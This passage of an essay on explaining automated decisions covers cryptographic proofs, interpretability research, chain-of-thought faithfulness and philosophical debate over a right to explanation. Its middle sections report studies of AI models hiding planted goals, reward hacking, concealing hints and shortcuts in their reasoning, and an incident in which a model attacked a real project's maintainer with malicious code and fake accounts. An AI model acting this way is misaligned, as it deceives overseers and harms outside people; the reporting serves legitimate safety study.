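The method would stop a bank from connecting its query page to a model that looks better than the one it really uses, since every answer would have to match the same commitment, c. Everyone has to check against the same published commitment, or the bank could keep a second one for favoured customers. The method would also have helped in Houston, where Judge Smith took an "accurate" score to mean one that SAS had correctly calculated by its own method from the right data. SAS could have proved the calculation to each teacher while keeping its code secret, but it could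 not have proved that it had used the right pupils' results.

Proving that a rule was applied consistently does not show that the rule is good. Robodebt applied the same averaging formula to everybody, so the Australian government could have proved procedural regularity while demanding money that people did not owe. Some kinds of fairness can also be proved, such as that a model gives race no weight. In *FairProof* (2024), Chhavi Yadav and colleagues built proofs that a small neural network treats a person much like similar people who differ in a sensitive characteristic. But someone has to decide which definition of fairness to prove, and proving that a model meets one definition does not show that it meets the others.

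A valid proof can also rest on false data. The applicant's file lists two years of credit history when she has four, so the proof shows only that the bank applied the rule correctly to the wrong number. She would probably notice the mistake when she checks the proof, because she has to enter the 2 herself. She could then enter 4 and ask the bank to prove the new result, which would just qualify her for the loan. An auditor who checked thousands of proofs by computer would miss the mistake.

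All this takes a fraction of a second for a weighted sum, but much longer for larger models. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that proving one run of a language model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes. *zkGPT* (2025), by Wenjie Qu and colleagues, cut the time for GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019, to under 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than a system published the year before. At 15 minutes per proof, a lender using a 13-billion-weight model for 1,000 decisions a day would need 250 hours of computing a day, or about eleven machines running around the clock.

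The lender could save most of that by proving only a sample of decisions, if a regulator chose the sample after the decisions were final. If the lender had broken its committed rule in 1 per cent of cases, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

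## Reading a neural network's mechanism and its own account

A cryptographic proof can show that a lender ran the model it had committed to, but not why the model's billions of weights produced a refusal. An investigator can study the computation that produced the refusal, but it is very hard to read. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break such computations down into steps that people can follow. The investigator can also read the model's own account, either its chain of thought (the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer) or what it writes when asked to explain itself. This account is easy to read but may be wrong about the cause.

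### From activations to features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and the model uses the results to choose the next token. Activations change with the text while the model's weights stay the same, so explaining a particular answer means working out what the activations represented.

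A network's individual neurons, the units that produce its internal numbers, are a poor guide to how it works. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a neuron typically does several unrelated jobs, probably in part because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns across many neurons that often correspond to a single recognisable concept.

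Sparse dictionary methods find features by trying to account for each list of activations with only a few of them. Write a for the activations, d_i for the pattern of feature i and f_i for how strongly that feature is active. In a simple version, a program chooses the patterns and strengths that minimise

|a − Σ f_i·d_i|² + λ·Σ f_i, with every f_i at least zero.

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises the use of features. The number λ sets the balance between them.

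In a model with two neurons, the program might find three patterns: (1, 0) for capital cities, (0, 1) for rhyme and (0.6, 0.8) for Texas. Activations of (3, 4) could then mean capital cities at strength 3 together with rhyme at strength 4, or Texas alone at strength 5. Both explanations rebuild the activations exactly, but the program picks Texas because its total strength is 5 rather than 7. Someone who looked only at the first neuron could not tell Texas from capital cities, because that neuron is active for both.

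Lindsey and colleagues used a more elaborate method of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that the AI developer Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a set of 30 million features to replace the model's neurons, and labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. People can often interpret the parts of the resulting replacement model, but it does not match the original perfectly, so for each prompt they added correction terms to cover the difference. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, without trying to explain them.

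### Tracing an answer and testing the trace

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. A contribution is the strength of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight connecting it to the later one. They removed the small contributions, grouped related features by hand and drew the rest as a diagram called an attribution graph. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Another path led from Dallas to "Austin" without going through Texas.

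An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento". Some of the internal checks are weaker evidence because the method of intervening guarantees part of their agreement with the graph. The researchers put most trust in changes to the model's answer, which the method doesn't guarantee.

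An intervention changes a step in the middle of the network's computation, whereas a counterfactual explanation changes the input. An intervention can therefore distinguish between two routes from the same input to the same output.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

That difference matters for a simple sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gives 95 as the answer to 36 + 59, and Lindsey and colleagues found that it gets there by parallel routes:

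- A rough route estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
- A precise route works out only the last digit. Features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The last-digit feature was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. For example, it helped the model complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the last-digit feature with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

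The researchers then asked the model how it had arrived at 95. It answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. These steps justify the answer, since anyone who follows them will get 95, but they are a false explanation of how the model got it. When the researchers traced the answer again in that same conversation, they found the same parallel routes as before.

They think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating texts in which people describe carrying, and it learned to add through training that strengthened whatever produced the right number. On this account, the model need not intend to deceive. People can also sincerely misdescribe how they reached a conclusion.

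Checking the answer would not reveal that the explanation was false, and even a wrong answer might not. If the rough route had put the sum near 82, the model would presumably have answered 85, which is also what someone gets by forgetting to carry. This hardly matters for a sum, but if a bank's language model wrongly gave an applicant's debts as the reason for refusing her, she would spend her appeal arguing about her debts.

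Most answers are harder to trace than this one. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their published examples from those. Even in these cases, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the rhyming couplets they studied. In the other half, either the model had not planned ahead or their method had missed the plan, so failing to find a mechanism is weak evidence that it isn't there.

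The work is also slow. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. At three hours each, 1,000 loan decisions would take one person 375 eight-hour days, and real loan applications are much longer than those prompts.

### What interpretability adds to an audit

An audit can be worth that effort when it covers a whole model rather than one decision. In the 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, only the team limited to queries failed to find the model's concealed aim. That aim concerned the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers had taught their model about supposed errors in such programs and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model came to do whatever it had been taught would score highly, including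 things the researchers had never rewarded.

The successful teams searched the training data, wrote prompts designed to reveal the model's aim, and used sparse autoencoders, a standard sparse dictionary method. The team that failed could also write prompts, but it lacked access to the training data and the model's internals. The clues in the data were documents about the errors the model was exploiting, so a team that found them by any method had most of the answer.

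The way a behaviour gets into a model affects how easy it is to find. In Sheshadri and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026), some models learned a hidden behaviour from documents describing it, as in the earlier audit, and others learned one from example conversations. The investigator was a language model that could make ten guesses about each target. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which had another model write many fragments of text for the target to complete.

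Tools that used the models' internals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for some of the models taught from documents. For comparable models taught from conversations, average success stayed at about 34 per cent. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the investigator ignored it or could not distinguish it from noise.

Both audits concerned behaviour that researchers had planted, whereas *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined behaviour that had not been planted. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". The names evidently caused most of these errors, because the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

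Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked another language model to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Giving that model three tools for reading the target model's activations did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in audits of planted behaviour. The tools usually picked up both the relevant detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output included a causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered the behaviour.

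They suggest that a planted behaviour is easier to spot because it shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation. An ordinary mistake comes from something already in the prompt, like the names of the inputs, and it is hard to tell which detail matters. The predictor in their test could only read activations, so the result doesn't count against interventions like the swap of Texas for California.

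Changing the prompt and asking again requires no access to the weights, and a full investigation of this kind cost one or two dollars. This seems a better method than studying activations for many questions about why a model gave an answer. It works less well when no clean change to the prompt exists, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test without saying so.

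One of the three tools is meant to make activations readable by anyone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier tools produced complex output that was hard to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the new tool, in which one language model describes an activation in words and a second rebuilds the activation from that description. Training favours descriptions that let the second model rebuild the activation accurately. The paper's abstract, reproduced by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), reports that investigators with this tool did better than others at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data.

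However, a description can be false even if a model can accurately rebuild the activations from it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a version whose training started from absurd descriptions. It rebuilt activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Presumably the autoencoder's two models can use almost any words as a code, provided they use them consistently. An auditor therefore has to test even a fluent description of a model's activations, just as she would test the model's own explanation.

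### Planted hints and missing reasons

A chain of thought is already in words, and the model writes it before answering, so the answer can depend on it, much as someone doing long multiplication on paper relies on the written steps. Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that the stated reasons match what caused the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that this reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, and that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer.

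In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured faithfulness by giving a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint towards one of the options, such as an expert's opinion or what looked like the answer key. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so an honest account of the model's reasoning should mention the hint.

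The models often did not mention the hint. According to the researchers' figures, reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length did not indicate openness. Rewarding correct answers during training made models only slightly more faithful before the improvement levelled off. When training led models to exploit a faulty scoring system, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

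Young ran a similar test on twelve models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six sorts of hint. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the cases where it appeared to change their answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not reliably better. It also depended on the hint:

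| Hint towards a wrong answer | Answers it changed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

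(The sixth sort of hint moved the target answer to the top of the list, and it changed too few answers to compare.)

The models were least open about the influence of an earlier answer. If that carries over from quiz questions to real decisions, it is a problem for appeals. A bank might ask a model to reconsider a refusal, with the first decision in the file. The model might then repeat the refusal because of that decision but mention only income and debts in its explanation.

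These percentages depend considerably on method. Young's main figure for overall acknowledgement, 69.7 per cent, comes from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure gave 82.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost double its earlier 39, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Some answers may also have changed by chance. Moving the target to the top of the list changed 186 answers. If a similar number of the 650 changes in the table's first row were accidental, with no influence to acknowledge, the models acknowledged about half of the remaining changes, not 35.5 per cent.

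People who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough count of keywords, the models referred to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A keyword can appear in text that doesn't acknowledge the hint's influence, and answers to quiz questions are usually short, so they leave little room to mention it. Still, a company that logs the reasoning but sends customers only the answer could know about influences on a decision that customers cannot see.

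Models also give unfaithful reasons when the prompt contains no artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that a model may give the same answer to two questions that call for opposite answers, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and argue for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length did this less often, but still did it.

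Inspection can sometimes show that a model didn't reach its answer the way it says it did. The Anthropic team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying a cosine by five, and told it that someone had worked out the answer as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. Tracing the features showed that it had obtained 0.8 by working backwards from the suggested answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes this as deciding on the result and then finding steps that lead to it.

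There is little sign yet that models can report on their own workings better than outsiders can, though it would help if they could. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Each improved, but the other model predicted its behaviour just as well after training on the same data. The models had apparently learned general facts about the behaviour from the examples, as an outside observer would.

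### When training penalises the reasoning

Developers can make written reasoning less faithful by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

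During training, the model discussed shortcuts less openly, with related terms appearing 61 per cent less often. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions also became 26 per cent more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

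If the number of shortcuts rose by that 26 per cent, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The ones the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the ones it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by how much the model wrote about shortcuts would have thought the penalty was working.

Google's report also describes a comparable run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any product, so the size of the effect could be different elsewhere. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Open disagreement at the Federal Reserve also fell once members knew that others would read their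 words. Some of that lost disagreement may have reflected bias, whereas an auditor loses useful evidence whenever a model stops mentioning its shortcuts.

### An attack the model called harmful

Even if a model's reasoning is not penalised, what the model says about an action can be a poor guide to whether it will take it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards were off. It attacked a real software project outside the exercise, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people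 or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. They restarted the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, with a simulator in place of the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the target.

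With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary that told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The model's answers show that it could draw the right conclusion from the information it had. They do not prove that the attacking copy reached the same judgement and ignored it, because a different copy answered the questions. They also show the limits of questioning, since an examiner who relied on them would have expected the model to stop.

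Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments that Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In one, it inferred that an AI was running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, though they knew too little about the training to be confident.

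Six of the seven models in this experiment, not just Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Anthropic's later models did so in at most 1 per cent.

Those later models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they would act as intended. The researchers could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognising tests. This is one of the questions developers would most like to answer by reliably reading a model's internals, but, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, they have no independent way to check an interpretability tool's results on it.

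The chain of thought was flawed, but it was the main evidence in this case. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify it, but say that without it they could not have understood the incident at all. The reasoning was useful even where it was wrong, because its bad arguments showed them what to test.

### Why a mechanism is not a justification

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model refuses an applicant and writes that her debts are too high for her income. Investigators with access to the weights find that features representing her neighbourhood contributed most to the refusal. When they suppress those features, the model approves her. This is strong evidence that the stated reason did not decide the case. A court reached a similar conclusion about the census question, but only because officials had left internal papers that contradicted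 the announcement. A model may leave no such papers, in which case its activations are the only internal record of how it decided.

The investigators could have learned much the same by changing her address and running the application again, if they had thought to do so. Looking inside the model is most useful when nobody knows which detail to change, or when the model might behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The investigators still need an intervention or a new prediction to confirm what they think they have found.

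But the finding doesn't settle whether the bank may refuse her, because that depends on the law and the lending policy, which can't be read from the model's activations. Even with a complete map of the network, the bank and the applicant would have the same dispute, though they would be arguing about the real cause of the refusal.

A model can also give a false explanation for a good answer. Claude's account of carrying the one was wrong, but 95 is still right because that depends on the rules of arithmetic, not on how Claude reached it. The attack by Mythos 5 could be the reverse case. Suppose its reasoning was faithful, and it attacked the maintainer because it believed he or she was a simulation. The explanation would be true, but the attack would still be unjustified because the evidence did not support that belief.

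A regulator also cannot learn from the mechanism why the bank chose this model, whether anyone tested it for this fault, or what will happen to the other people refused for the same reason. The bank and the model's developer have to answer those questions.

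## Whether explanation is owed, and whether machines should meet a higher standard

The law already requires the bank to answer some of an applicant's questions. Philosophers ask whether she would be entitled to answers even without that law. Those who think so disagree about whether the bank owes her the reasons it refused her, a justification of the scoring system as a whole, or a look at how the model works.

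### Reasons that everyone could accept

A forum that judges an actor's account may not share the actor's standards. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) illustrates this with a refused loan. The bank says that its model has predicted repayment well. The applicant replies that she distrusts machine learning, or that it is unfair to judge her by how other people behaved. Always applying the bank's standards would make accountability a formality, while always applying the applicant's would let anyone with unusual beliefs block an accurate and carefully built system.

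Binns's solution is public reason, an idea from political philosophers such as John Rawls. It requires people to justify the rules they impose on one another by principles that all reasonable people could accept. Even if the Pope knew God's will directly, a state could not fairly coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The bank would likewise have to defend its data, its error rates and its threshold of 0.80 on shared grounds, such as equal opportunity and widely accepted science. The same limit applies to complaints, so a religious group that landlords used to favour has no grievance when a new scoring system stops favouring it.

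This is a demand for a justification of the system, and the bank could often provide one without opening the model to inspection. Binns thinks that a system's purpose sometimes matters more than how it arrives at an output. But if the bank can say only that a neural network produced the refusal, its justification may fail by default.

He leaves open what the shared principles are, and people who all believe in equal opportunity can still disagree about whether a lender may use someone's neighbourhood to predict repayment. The bank might also convince everyone that its system is justified without anyone noticing that this applicant's file is missing two years of credit history.

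### Being able to speak up for oneself

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) starts from the person affected. She illustrates what can go wrong with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without learning the charge. Her real example is Sarah Bax, a maths teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs partly because of a secret statistical model. Bax asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

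People in this position lack what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. They cannot comment usefully on the rules, plan their lives around them or get mistakes corrected. She argues that people have a right to explanation because it protects their interest in self-advocacy better than the alternatives, and imposes a burden that nobody could reasonably reject. The right applies only to institutions, public or private, that have power over people and that people cannot realistically avoid.

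Such an institution owes people a mostly general explanation. It should state its rule, the main reasons for the rule, and what tends to bring about the result the rule rewards. A bank might say that it favours people with low debts relative to their income, explain why, and tell applicants what generally helps borrowers to repay. It would not usually have to disclose the motives behind one decision or the details of the model. Most people lack the time and training to use even a simple explanation, so they should also have free help from experts, as welfare claimants once had caseworkers they could telephone.

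People may need an explanation to see that they have a case, and evidence to win it. In Stewart's 168 disputes, the challengers who had explanations but no evidence all lost. Vredenburgh answers the view that people need evidence more than explanations with the case of Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder. Behm had evidence, since a friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that it might support a complaint of discrimination, which most fathers would not have seen. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign.

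Vredenburgh's account is weaker on cost. An accurate explanation of a complex system may be unintelligible, a simple one may be wrong, and one tailored to each person would be expensive. She answers that institutions can describe the system with simplified rules, which existing software can produce cheaply. That looks optimistic, given that explanation methods disagreed on German credit records, and an expert who had only the simplified rule could not tell where it departed from the model. She accepts that some systems resist simplification. When the stakes are high and the system imposes harms or decides entitlements, she would forbid procedures that leave people no chance to understand how to comply.

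### Power that the public can check

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that authority depends partly on people being able to tell that someone has it. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 residents at random as litter constables, tells only those chosen, and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. The constable was properly chosen but cannot show it, so it is doubtful whether the passer-by has any reason to obey. Under what Lazar calls the publicity requirement, reasonably competent citizens must be able to determine whether those with power over them have a right to it and are using it properly.

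On Lazar's view, the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person refused. They need not explain every decision, but they must be able to do so if asked. Lazar wants to know which rules and data a system uses, who authorised it, and whether it treats like cases alike. He also wants to know whether a slight change in the data, or another equally good model, would have reversed the result. Somebody has to run the model to find that out, so his argument requires more inspection than Binns's or Vredenburgh's. The public's representatives could inspect the system in private, as they might with military software.

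Lazar argues that justifying the outcome is not enough. A wise and benevolent dictator might be able to justify every decision, but people would still have reason to overthrow him. To the objection that patients sensibly accept treatments that work for reasons nobody understands, Lazar replies that trials can verify a treatment, and that doctors are usually trustworthy and want what their patients want. Those conditions often don't hold for a benefits agency or a social media company.

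A private bank is an awkward case for this theory. Lazar distinguishes companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright law, from those that operate with the public's permission. Companies in the second group must still show that they are authorised, but they may not have to meet the full standards of fair procedure. The refused applicant would therefore do better to rely on Vredenburgh's argument, which depends mainly on whether the applicant can manage without the bank.

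Behrends, Basl and Grant, in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about. Some concern what the decision-maker believes and others how it acts, and using automated systems sometimes violates them. These duties seem to apply first to what the bank must understand when it decides, and only then to what it tells her. A bank that does not know what its model responds to can hardly be sure that it has considered her properly, even if it later writes her a clear explanation.

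Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, asks who gains power from each kind of account. A counterfactual explanation helps people get what they want, but also gives the state a say in how they live. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency whose software tells parents what they must change to keep their child, such as moving house or giving up alcohol. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and no way to question the advice. Technical transparency mostly empowers AI experts, whom voters cannot remove. Pamuk would rather have governments justify whole systems in terms the public can follow, by standards that citizens have set politically.

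That would suit a debate about whether the agency should use such software at all, but it would not help parents whom the software had mistaken for someone else. Experts would still have to check the government's factual claims.

### Doubts about a general right

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would be valuable but doubts that people have a right to them. She says people want explanations so they can check decisions for fairness, keep some control over their lives and notice wider social harm. To serve these aims, an explanation must identify something that made a difference to the decision, in enough detail for the purpose.

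A bank might tell an applicant that it refused her mortgage because she had no long-term loan history. This is enough if she wants to know what to change. If she wants to know whether the rule is fair, she also needs to know why loan history counts. It may show how responsibly people use credit, or it may simply go along with being rich. Taylor thinks that people often need such reasons, and raises three difficulties:

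- In complex systems, nobody may be able to identify reliably what made the difference.
- A program has no reasons of its own, so asking it for them may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained.
- Meeting the demand would mean an overhaul of banking, medicine, policing and much else, with far more scrutiny than human bank managers ever faced.

The first difficulty depends on the question. A bank can easily produce a counterfactual explanation, but identifying everything that mattered, or saying why, is much harder.

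One reply to the second point is that the bank has reasons even if its software does not. People chose what the model predicts, which facts it may use and where to set the threshold. Taylor anticipates this reply but observes that companies usually keep those reasons secret too. That is true, but it is a weak objection to a right that would be meant to end such secrecy.

On the third point, Vredenburgh cites many laws that already require reasons in employment, credit and public administration. But those laws require less than Taylor thinks people need, so they show only that a modest right to explanation is not too burdensome.

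Taylor proposes judging automated decisions by their outcomes instead. If a lender consistently favours the rich, that warrants action, whatever happens inside its model. She admits that nobody has yet worked out how well information about outcomes would protect fairness or personal control.

A bank learns whether the people it gave loans to repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. It could find out by lending to a random sample of them. If it had estimated a repayment chance of about 0.75 for 200 of these borrowers, and 150 of them repaid, the bank would know that its estimates were about right in that range. The experiment would still not reveal that one applicant's file contained a mistake, because a single mistake hardly changes an average.

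Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to explanation in *No right to an explanation* (2025). According to a summary by the research group MINT, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Huang and Grote group them with Taylor among critics who think such a right would demand more than public policy or even good scientific practice now provides.

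The refused applicant's case supports the critics, since a right to correct her file would help her more than an explanation of the score. But that right would not be enough if the file were correct and the model had scored her wrongly. The critics seem right that the duty to explain should vary with the decision, and Vredenburgh already exempts low-stakes decisions and institutions that people can easily avoid. The remaining disagreement is largely about how many decisions are serious enough for the duty to apply.

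### Keeping the reasons and dropping the transparency

Some philosophers would replace transparency with what they call justifiability, which requires a justification for a program's decisions but not an account of how it reached them. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care by ranking them on expected medical costs. Because less money was spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated black patients' needs. Someone could have known exactly how it calculated expected costs without realising that cost was a poor substitute for need.

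These philosophers therefore imagine a second program that produces an argument for the first one's recommendation. For a patient with cancer, the argument might be that palliative care fits the medical evidence and the patient's values. The first program may have reached its recommendation differently, but this would not matter if the argument was sound and the doctor and patient could check it. They claim that such arguments would serve fairness, planning, appeals and trust at least as well as transparency does.

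How much the arguments help depends on how well people can spot the bad ones. Suppose the first program is right 80 per cent of the time, and its users reject 60 per cent of the bad arguments and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the good ones. Of every 100 recommendations, they accept 72 that are right and 8 that are wrong, so the advice they follow is right 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose the second program becomes so persuasive that they reject only 10 per cent of the bad arguments. They then accept 72 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones, so the advice they follow is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as it would be without the arguments.

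A doctor who wants the patient to do well has good reason to look for flaws. A bank that expects a lawsuit would rather have the persuasive program. Wilbur Ross's staff supplied a respectable argument for the census question that was unrelated to his reason for wanting it. Justifiability could replace transparency where both sides want the same thing and can judge the argument for themselves. Even in the hospital case, Obermeyer's team relied partly on inspection. They could trace the disparity to its source because they knew that the program was predicting costs.

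### The double standard argument

Another group of critics grants that people want to see inside machines, but asks why they do not want the same from human deciders. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics of AI overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs their argument:

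1. Opaque AI systems are no less transparent than the people who make decisions.
2. If they are no less transparent than people, it is a mistake to complain that they should be more so.
3. The complaint is therefore a mistake.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Zerilli and colleagues want machines' decisions to be explained the way people explain their own to one another, in terms of beliefs and aims, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the "intentional stance". A bank, for example, would say what its system was trying to achieve and which facts it took into account, but would not have to describe the network's internal design.

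### How well people know their own reasons

The first premise rests on psychology. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The shoppers chose the right-most pair more than three times as often as the left-most, but explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. When asked whether the position could have mattered, almost all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour as an onlooker would, by guessing at plausible causes.

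The experiment has a well-known weakness. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each pair to the one before if it seemed at least as good. If so, position would have affected their choices only through their judgements of quality, and citing quality as their reason would have been honest and fairly accurate.

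Later experiments avoid this problem by asking people to explain choices they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, the researchers used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most 26 per cent of the swaps, including swaps they mentioned suspecting only afterwards. Some gave reasons that could not have influenced their choice. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

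Researchers have found this effect, called choice blindness, with other materials. Hall and colleagues found that shoppers tasting jam and tea missed most of the swaps. In a 2013 study, they secretly altered voters' answers to a political questionnaire, and the voters corrected only 22 per cent of the altered answers. A team in Argentina led by Andrés Rieznik also found choice blindness in political opinions, though people were less confident about the answers the researchers had changed, as if they had partly noticed.

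Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the test with faces, but first had an interviewer guide some participants through how they had made their choice. Those participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps, compared with 33 per cent without the interview. The study was small, and the interview may simply have fixed the chosen face in their memory. Still, the result suggests that careful questioning can make people's reports of how they chose more reliable.

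This evidence does not show that human deciders are always as opaque as machines. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, notes that Zerilli and colleagues move from evidence that people are frequently mistaken about their motives to the much stronger claim that human decisions are no more transparent than those of machines. Most of the experiments also concern quick choices with little at stake. A benefits officer who works through a form and writes down her findings leaves a better record of how she decided than a shopper choosing stockings.

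### Why judges seem easier to understand than software

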